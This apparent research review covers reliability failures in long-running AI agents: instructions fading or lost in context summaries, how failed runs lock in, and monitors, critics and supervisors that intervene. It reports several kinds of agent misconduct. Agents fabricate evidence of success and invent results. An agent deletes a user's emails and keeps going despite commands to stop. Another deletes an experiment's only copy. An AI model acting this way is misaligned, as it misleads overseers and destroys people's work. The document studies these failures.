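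The anchor's effect was less durable on another measure. Ding and colleagues asked Sonnet 5 for outputs in strict formats, such as a table with exact column names. Just after the anchor, 95.0% of outputs were correct, compared with 82.1% without it. About 100 messages later, this had fallen to 85.4%. The unit-conversion exchange worked about as well at first and its effect also faded, so the specific content of the exchange mattered little here. How long a reminder lasts, and whether it needs repeating, depends on the behaviour.

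### Reminders at the moment of decision

Software can remind a programming agent of an instruction when an event makes it relevant. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes this approach in OpenDev, an open-source agent. OpenDev watches for particular events and inserts guidance just before the model decides what to do, to counter what Bui calls "instruction fade-out". This avoids repeating every rule on every turn, but the developer has to anticipate which events call for which reminder. Bui offers the design as a lesson from building the system, not as the result of a controlled experiment.

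In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a second model to choose when to remind the main agent. After each step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages and updates a store of requirements, facts about the environment and past attempts. It then either writes a short reminder for the main agent or sends nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, although the records listed them as a regular member. The main agent granted compensation based on the claim when it worked alone, but relied on the records when it received a reminder.

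With Claude Opus 4.6 as a memory agent supplying reminders, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39 of 85 command-line tasks instead of 32. On 278 customer-service tasks, its success rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Some of this gain may come from getting advice from a stronger model. When Opus 4.6 gave reminders to another copy of itself, the gains were only two command-line tasks and 2.5 percentage points in customer service.

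A separate comparison on the customer-service tasks changed one part of the system at a time:

| Help given to Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Reminder only when judged useful | 61.2% |
| Reminder at every step | 61.5% |
| Reminders without a stored memory | 60.8% |
| The whole memory at every step | 58.6% |

The choice to stay silent made almost no difference to the average, and reminders written without the memory store did nearly as well as those written with it. Both results are compatible with much of the benefit coming from the stronger model's advice. Showing the whole memory appears to help less than selecting the relevant parts, but the difference is only about seven tasks.

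In a test with open models, the researchers trained a memory agent with 27 billion parameters to help a main agent with 122 billion. The main agent's success rate on the command-line tasks rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks. A stronger adviser can't explain the gain, because the memory agent was the smaller model. Before training, the same memory agent had slightly lowered the main agent's performance on a validation set, so a poorly chosen reminder can do harm.

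### What summaries leave out

A reminder can renew attention to an instruction that is still in the context, but compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can delete the instruction itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a prediction about what the rest of the session will need. The summary's wording can also change how settled a decision seems or how cautious the agent should be.

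Summaries easily lose rules because a rule may not matter again until much later. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

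Test scores can hide this loss. The two models with million-token contexts did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. An agent can check its progress by rereading its working files, but it can't recover from them a rule that appeared only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found no clear benefit from saving a full copy of the earlier context to disk. The agent has to open that copy to recover a rule, and a summary that omits the rule gives it no reason to look.

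*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full context, none of the models broke it. They did what the rule prohibited in 30% of cases after one compaction, and in 47% when they had never been given the rule. In a check of 81 compacted cases, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary had left it out.

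Two further tests on the model GLM-5.1 suggest that deleting the rules caused the violations. The model never broke the rules in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but broke them 60% of the time with a summary that omitted them. When the rules were put back into the same summary, it never broke them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also found that violations rose only when compaction removed the constraints.

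The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with summaries written by a DeepSeek model. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that remained in the summaries fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen deliberately used tight limits, so the 30% figure may be too high for software that writes longer summaries.

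Violations of company-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Persona drift, by contrast, changed little after compaction, probably because a summary of coding work is still the kind of text that causes it. Ding and colleagues found an average change of −0.03 points across 169 compactions.

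In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported a case outside the laboratory. Yue had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. By Yue's account, the agent then lost the instruction and began trying to delete emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that it continued despite repeated commands to stop. The lost instruction can't explain why it continued, because those commands came after the loss.

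Software can protect rules by keeping them out of the material it summarises. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, and by 45 points when it was in a memory entry. Reinserting the rules after every compaction brought violations back to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. To do this, the software has to identify which text is a rule, which is easy when a developer has marked it in advance but harder when it is half a sentence in an ordinary request, as Yue's was.

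## When failed agent runs go wrong

An agent can fail even if its instructions stay in the context and its goal never changes. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which failing runs go wrong. They used Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal and automatic tests check the final result. Seven models each worked with three agent programs. The researchers kept the 89 tasks that had results for all 21 combinations. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed.

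Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and corrected the labels. The two people agreed closely, although starting from the same draft may have increased their agreement.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run. The decisive error, which need not be the first error, is the one that in hindsight determined that the run would fail. Lock-in is the step after which they observed no recovery. The first visible sign is the first output that exposes the problem, such as an error message.

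In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes are recorded by the program Git. At step 2 it ran a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the model assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on building the site in the wrong folder, and it wrote every page there without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the files to Git and got an error that the folder was not a repository.

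| Point in the run | Website example | Median of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | step 2 | step 7 |
| Lock-in | step 6 | about step 12 |
| First visible sign | step 23 | about step 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so at least half of the decisive errors came early relative to that length. They left little time for repair. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was only one step, although the medians for the two are five steps apart. The two fell on the same step in 39% of failures. The gap was at least three steps in 44% of failures and more than ten in 239 runs.

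A locked-in run may still have been recoverable. In the website example, Git's message at step 23 showed the problem, and the agent could presumably still have moved its pages into the right folder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and call such errors only "empirically unrecoverable".

### Causes and recoveries

False premises caused 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other cause. In these cases, the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked. One agent tried to create a shared folder with "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the reply "sudo: not found". This meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. Missing knowledge caused 24.0% of decisive errors, and neglecting a stated requirement caused 14.9%.

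Overall, Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to agents that ignored, forgot or misread information they already had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in 95 failed multi-agent runs, which a Claude model annotated. In 68 of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. The sample exaggerates this neglect because it includes only failed runs, and teams that used such evidence well would often have succeeded.

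Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs, about 433, had also made at least one error and recovered from it. Another 1,184 runs made an error and failed, so roughly 27% of all runs with an error still succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar recovery rate of 30.5% after a first mistake. Its 2,518 runs covered programming, terminal work and biology, and may include some of the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied.

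Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs that received a signal, the agent responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Part of this gap arises because successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents have the whole run to respond, whereas half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

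### Fabricated success

After lock-in, only 18% of failing agents stopped quickly. Another 24% mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and their attempts used 39% of all steps after lock-in.

In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate in response to failure, rather than fail because they fabricate. The timing fits this, but an agent that fakes a result also stops trying to produce a real one, so annotators could have placed lock-in at a step because the fabrication began there.

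Rahman and colleagues found that some runs passed the final test even though the agent had invented a result instead of computing it. In another passing run, the agent had deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space.

### Early errors without dangerous early steps

Each run has only one decisive error, so these errors would cluster near the beginning even if every step carried the same risk. A median of step 7 therefore doesn't by itself show that the first few steps are especially dangerous.

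Suppose a run that hasn't yet made a decisive error has a 9.4% chance of making one at each step. The chance that it has made one by step t is

1 − (1 − 0.094)ᵗ

which reaches about 50% at step 7. Of 1,000 such runs, 94 would make their decisive error at step 1, 52 at step 7 and 14 at step 20. The numbers fall because fewer and fewer runs are left without an error, although step 20 is exactly as risky as step 1 for a run that gets there. The observed median therefore can't show that early steps are more dangerous.

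Statisticians call this per-step chance the hazard. To measure it, researchers would have to divide the number of decisive errors at each step by the number of runs that reach that step without a decisive error, including runs that later succeed. They can't calculate it from the medians alone.

The mean is weak evidence that the hazard isn't constant. A constant hazard of 9.4% would put the mean decisive error at step 10.6, but the observed mean was 11.9, so there were somewhat more late errors than a constant hazard would produce. A hazard that falls during a run could explain this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks. If half of all runs have a constant hazard of 20% and half have 5%, the average hazard is 12.5% at step 1. By step 11, most of the high-hazard runs have gone wrong, and the average among the remaining runs is 7.3%, although the hazard hasn't changed in any single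 run.

The same problem affects research on task length. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents' results on research-engineering tasks fit well with a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Ord revised this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found a falling hazard for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves can't settle whether the hazard falls within a task, because a curve that seems to show a falling hazard could also come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising one.

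Zhao also measured errors directly by having the small model Qwen3-8B work through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. In one experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. In the longer task, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant chance of error per step would imply, so later steps were more likely to go wrong. The result may not carry over to programming, where the first steps often involve working out what the task is.

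The step 7 figure also depends on the models. Zhao, Li and colleagues collected runs from May 2025 onwards, using models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. By September 2026, an agent that Rahman and colleagues tested had a success rate of 81.8% on Terminal-Bench without help from their error-finding model. If better models reduced the hazard from 9.4% to 2%, the median decisive error would come at step 34 in runs long enough to reach it.

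### What hindsight labels measure

The Terminal-Bench annotators looked for a decisive error in runs they knew had failed, and such a search can find one even in a run that had almost no chance of success from the start. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model eight attempts at each of 150 programming tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28 others. On those 28, its chance of success was probably close to zero before the first step, so no later error could lower it by much. The same may be true of many Terminal-Bench failures, since a lack of knowledge or skill caused 32.8% of the decisive errors.

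Differences in task difficulty can also make failures look more predictable than they are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and one that it solved in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without looking at any of the runs. In comparisons between runs of the same task by the same model, predictors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run and improved later.

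These low early scores don't show that the outcome was still open, because a predictor can't detect a silent error. In the Terminal-Bench study, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they had already locked in. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

Resampling can show whether a step labelled as a mistake changed the outcome. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They restored the files and programs to their state at various steps and let the agent continue from there, about 331 times per run. Four OpenAI models had separately marked the first mistake in each run. For 66% of these labels, the estimated chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step where it fell most. A human annotator did little better, with no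 fall at five of the ten labels tested.

Part of this poor result is easy to explain. In 43 of 162 cases, the chance of success was already close to zero before the label, so it had little room to fall. Many estimates also used only 16 continuations, too few to detect small drops reliably. The models were looking for the first mistake, while the Terminal-Bench annotators were looking for the decisive one, so the experiment doesn't directly test those annotators' labels.

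The measured drops partly support the idea that runs fail early. The largest drop in a run came at a median of 28% of the way through. But in 30 of the 47 failures, the largest drop made up less than half of the total loss. These runs failed gradually, so calling any one step decisive would be misleading. The largest drop is also hard to locate, even by resampling. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time.

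### Actions that change the environment

The danger of a step may depend more on what the agent does than on when it does it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates mutating actions, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file, from non-mutating ones, which only gather information. It analyses runs on τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. For each run, it measures how far the number of actions of each type differs from that in a correct reference run.

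Each additional mismatch multiplies the odds of success by the odds ratio in the table. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

| Model | Airline, mutating | Airline, non-mutating | Shop, mutating | Shop, non-mutating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task, or odds of 4 to 1. One mutating mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.13, which lowers the chance to about 34%. One non-mutating mismatch lowers the chance only from 80% to 79%. Mutating actions made up 14% to 18% of all steps, so most of the measured risk was associated with a small part of each run.

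The scoring explains some of this, because τ-Bench grades a run largely by whether the database ends up in the correct state. An unwanted cancellation therefore fails the test almost automatically, while an extra search doesn't affect the grade. The measure also counts actions regardless of their details, so an agent has no mismatch if it cancels the wrong booking instead of the right one, or if it looks up the correct policy and misreads it.

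The resampled programming runs suggest that failures can start while the agent is reading. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of 47 runs. The agent was reading at 81% of the largest drops and editing at only 6%, but reading made up 75% of all steps, so it was only slightly overrepresented. The two findings are compatible because an agent can form a false belief while reading and do no damage until it acts on it. In the website example, the agent formed the false belief at step 2 and misplaced the files later.

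### Settling early without being right

An agent can also settle on an interpretation early without making an obvious error. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, call this premature commitment if it keeps the agent from using evidence that should change its course. They looked for signs of early settling in the internal representations of Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 100 questions ten times each, searching for information as it went. For each question, they measured how similar the representations were across the ten runs at step 4.

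When the representations were more similar, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this correlation came from runs that had found the same documents. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and the link with the representations disappeared once the researchers accounted for that overlap. On hard questions, there was no link even before that adjustment (−0.02).

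Similarity also didn't show whether the answer was right. It averaged 0.903 on questions the model usually answered correctly and 0.932 on those where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. This measure can show that repeated runs have converged, but showing that they converged too soon would require evidence that the agent should have changed course and didn't.

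Encouraging commitment didn't improve the answers either. At step 3, Mehta and Datta told the model to commit to one strategy. Run lengths varied 28% less than with an equally long neutral instruction, but accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 90.2% with the neutral instruction and 92.3% with no added instruction. The small accuracy gap between the two instructions could be due to chance. In the original runs, the model had answered 64 of the 100 questions correctly all ten times and 23 incorrectly all ten times, so for most questions the differences between runs didn't affect whether the answer was right.

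## Correcting a run early or late: the experiments

Annotated coding failures often contain a decisive error near the beginning, but this doesn't show that an early correction would have saved the run. The agent might ignore the correction, or the correction might disrupt a run that was going well. To find out whether early corrections help, researchers have to intervene in some runs, leave comparable runs alone and compare the results.

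### Supplying missing information at different times

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, varied when an agent received a missing part of its instructions. They used 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks. Each task lacked its goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a date range) or background context. A message later supplied the missing part, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." It came at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average length of the same model's runs with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions.

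The experiments ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Each model ran each of its tasks three times per condition, for a total of over 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of task–model pairs with at least one success in three runs. MCP-Atlas tests software tool use in short runs of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

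| Benchmark and missing part | Pairs | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
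| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through the run did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but an agent that learned it at 70% did no better than one that never learned it. The benefit of supplying missing inputs declined more slowly, perhaps because an agent can often find the right data by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway, but the evidence is weak because the scores at 30% and 50% exceed the baseline by only 0.03, or about one pair.

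They explain the decline with an upper bound on the value of information (VOI), which here means the gain in success from receiving the missing part at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is commitment, the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing part. For goals on MCP-Atlas, VOI(0) is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. If half of the actions so far had depended on a guess about the goal, the message could add at most 0.20. C should rise quickly when the goal is missing, because a goal affects almost everything an agent does, and more slowly when an input is missing, because an input affects only the steps that use the data.

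Gulati and colleagues didn't measure C, so the experiment doesn't test the bound directly. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions, which is often false in programming. On SWE-Bench Pro, a goal supplied 90% of the way through the run still added 0.25 of a possible 0.37. If the bound held, at most a third of the earlier actions could have depended on the goal. More likely, the agents went back and rewrote their code.

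The sharp early decline rests on few cases. The 18 pairs for MCP-Atlas goals correspond to 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 successes at the five times, and several pairs share a task. The latest point at which statistical tests found a reliable benefit was 30%, and only for goals and constraints without which the task would fail.

The paper's results contradict the stronger claim in its abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, all four kinds of information still beat the baseline when given at 90%, including constraints, which scored 0.68 compared with 0.56. Some of these tasks needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late messages look somewhat better than they were. The best support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where input information given at 90% fell short of the baseline by about two pairs out of 28.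 On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the timing of goal information had no clear effect, but few runs succeeded there even with complete instructions.

In 300 other sessions on TheAgentCompany, agents could ask the user for missing details, and the prompt encouraged them to. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these questions too late to clarify goals, but their standard for what counts as too late comes mainly from MCP-Atlas.

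### Rescued runs and ruined runs

A clarification gives the agent information it lacked. An automatic monitor usually provides less, since it may only estimate that the run is likely to fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor in *The Intervention Paradox*. A small critic model read each step and intervened, up to three times per run, when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%. One version undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Another left the action in place and added a warning to reconsider.

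Whether this helps depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the recovery rate (the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues) and d the disruption rate (the share of succeeding runs that it ruins). Rescues add p × r to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p) × d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

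p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.12) and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.56). The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so intervention should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. The rescues outweighed the losses because so few runs would have succeeded without intervention.

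The full test on 202 ALFWorld tasks showed a gain, but a smaller one than the pilot predicted. At the test's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's values of r and d would give a gain of 8 points, but the best of four variants gained 2.8. The pilot had only 16 successes in 150 runs (10.7%), far too few to estimate the disruption rate d precisely. Any value of d from 30% to 80% would be plausible, which puts the threshold between 71% and 87%.

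Part of d and r is also due to chance. If an agent had an 11% chance of success on every task, repeating all the tasks with no intervention would, on average, turn 89% of its successes into failures and 11% of its failures into successes. The net change would be zero, even though d would be 89%. For a single pilot, the formula gives the same answer as subtracting one success rate from the other. It adds information only if r and d stay stable when the failure rate changes, which they didn't on ALFWorld.

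The same critic lowered the accuracy of the model MiniMax-M2.1 by 26 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The model answered 64% correctly on its own and 38% when the critic could undo its actions. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 in offline tests over three models, meaning it scored a step from a failing run above one from a successful run 94% of the time. For MiniMax alone, the AUROC was 0.90. The critic therefore predicted failure well, but MiniMax handled interruptions badly. It never gave an answer in 46% of runs with the critic, compared with 3% without. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points on the same questions, and Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7.

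Predicting more accurately which runs will fail would have limited benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that undoing steps only in runs that were going to fail would gain 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each question twice and always keeping the better answer would gain 7 to 11 points, though this also assumes a perfect judge and takes twice the computation.

### Harm from the earliest interventions

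Every disruption on HotPotQA hit a run that would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one case, the agent knew at once that Laurie Metcalf was the *Roseanne* star who appeared in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, and the agent began searching. The critic then intervened again, and the agent ran out of steps without giving the answer.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. But in these runs the first step was also the last, so the result is about interrupting an agent that is about to finish, and is weak evidence about the opening of a long run. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B got 53% correct when its actions could be undone only after step 5, compared with 51% with the critic at its normal setting and 57% with no intervention. On ALFWorld, where runs are longer and usually fail, the same restriction removed the benefit. Warnings throughout the run raised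 success from 5.8% to 8.6%, but giving warnings only late in the run left it at 5.8%, and undoing only late steps lowered it to 4.3%.

On HotPotQA, undoing a step scored about 2 to 5 points higher than warning the agent, for each model. On ALFWorld, it scored slightly lower than warning for Qwen-3-8B. A more detailed warning wasn't reliably better. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the problem, Qwen-3-8B's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without intervention, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

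### Intervening on a specific problem

The critic's warning didn't identify the problem. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for particular problems, such as invalid actions, loops and claims the evidence doesn't support. When it finds one, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries and uses them to guide the agent's next step.

The effect of Sentry's guidance was measured by copying the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry had intervened on a loop or a reasoning problem. One copy received the guidance and the other continued alone. The agent got past the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the others. The guided copy had the better final score in 74 pairs and the worse one in 25, and the remaining 101 pairs tied. By luck alone, each copy would win about equally often, so the guidance clearly helped. Sentry's own model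 judged whether the agent had recovered, and human annotators agreed with 82% of the judgments they checked.

The timing of interventions mattered a great deal. On WebShop, the shopping benchmark, the average reward was 0.170 for the agent alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Sentry ran without its check for whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136. In a separate test, showing the agent all the lessons throughout the run lowered the reward from 0.364 to 0.296. A reminder of a standing rule applies at every step, but a lesson about escaping a loop can mislead an agent that isn't in one.

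Agents also recover from many errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors by agents working on computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of them, typically within two or three steps. They recovered from 55% of errors on general computer tasks and 33% on web tasks. A monitor that intervenes at once would interrupt many of these recoveries, but the study doesn't show that waiting is better, because it didn't test any interventions. An agent that recovered in three steps might have recovered in one with help.

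### Restarting and returning to an earlier point

The later a correction comes, the more faulty text the context contains. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that the recovery rate of incorrect reasoning traces fell from 62.9% in the first of five stages to 24.9% in the last, and interprets this as errors becoming entrenched. But some of the decline comes from selecting traces that ended with a wrong answer, since their chance of success must fall to zero by the end, whatever caused the error.

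Restarting removes the faulty text. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares retrying in the same context with starting afresh. Let p₀ be the chance of success in a clean context and p₁ the chance when the context contains a failed attempt. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

retries in the same context: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

In software repair, a clean attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = 0.761, and a retry with a failed attempt still in context succeeds with probability p₁ = 0.113. At these rates, at least one of three attempts succeeds 98.6% of the time if each starts from a clean context, and 81.2% of the time if all three share one context. Clean restarts therefore solve 21% more tasks with the same number of attempts.

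This calculation treats all tasks as equally hard. If the agent could always solve 76.1% of tasks and never the rest, a clean restart would not help, because every task that failed once would fail again. Real agents fall between these two cases, so 21% is probably too high. Retries could also have a low success rate because the tasks that failed are harder, and not because the context is contaminated.

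A restart also throws away useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) presents a compromise for programming agents. When a monitor stops a run, a new run begins without the old conversation but can inspect the old code edits and keep or discard them. This method worked better than restarting from nothing. The paper rejects written summaries of the failed attempt because they tied the new run to the old mistakes.

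In other designs, the agent decides when to go back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the conversation and the files to an earlier checkpoint and adds a record of what went wrong. The tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson from the abandoned path. Neither design can help an agent that doesn't notice its mistake, which was common in the annotated coding failures.

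### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Stopping a run saves the computation that the rest of it would have used, but doesn't rescue the run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, where a round is one action and the environment's response.

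Some probes worked earlier than others. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the Qwen-2.5-7B probe already had an AUROC of 0.86 after round 1. On WebShop, the Qwen3-1.7B probe started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by round 3, while the Llama-3.2-3B probe stayed near chance for the first two rounds. A monitor that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, was barely better than chance in round 1 and became useful around rounds 3 and 4.

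Each check can wrongly stop a successful run, and these errors accumulate. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how many of the same runs they both stop. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for the share of successful runs that must pass all six checks, then searched for the thresholds that saved the most tokens while meeting it. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved.

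| Task and model | Single check, 90% survive | Up to six checks, 90% survive | Up to six checks, 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

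Spreading the checks over several rounds helped most where the signal came late. Checking early can save more computation, but a single early check has to rely on a weak signal. On ALFWorld, the system saved only 10.7% of computation for Qwen-2.5-7B at the 95% target and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, because it stopped few runs when there was too little evidence.

In the best case, the agent kept 90% of its successes with about 40% of the tokens, or 2.3 times as many successes per token. Ruan and colleagues didn't test whether using the saved tokens for new attempts would solve more tasks. The tested tasks weren't in the probes' training data, but the probes may still be detecting that a task is hard, in which case a new attempt would probably fail too. The models had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers calculated the savings from recorded runs, without measuring the overhead of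 running the probes in a live system.

### Training a supervisor to steer

Most of these systems use a fixed rule or a model not trained for the task to decide how to intervene. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to supervise a 7-billion-parameter search agent. At each step, the supervisor estimated how much the next action mattered to the outcome. If the estimate was high enough, it reasoned at length and wrote a short note that the agent saw for one action only.

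Training used a form of resampling. At a chosen point in a run, the supervisor wrote four different notes, and the agent continued twice from each and twice with no note. A note earned a reward according to how well the continuations answered the question. The supervisor also learned to rank points in a run by how far its notes moved the result from the result without a note:

priority = average of |score with a note − score without a note|

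Because the ranking uses the absolute value, a point also gets high priority if most notes there do harm. The ranking shows only where the run is sensitive to notes, so the training on notes has to ensure that they help.

The researchers compared this with using the same model to write a plan before the run or to check the answer afterwards. The next table shows the change in average score across seven question sets. The agent alone scored 42.7 out of 100.

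| Use of the supervisor | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before the run | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Notes during the run | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Check after the answer | −1.1 | +2.2 |

Notes given during the run helped most, with about one per question. In a harder setting, the supervisor oversaw five agents with different roles and could return their work for revision. When an untrained supervisor reviewed every handoff, the score fell by 7.1 points and the agents took 24 turns per question instead of 9. With a trained supervisor, the same arrangement raised the score by 5.3 points.

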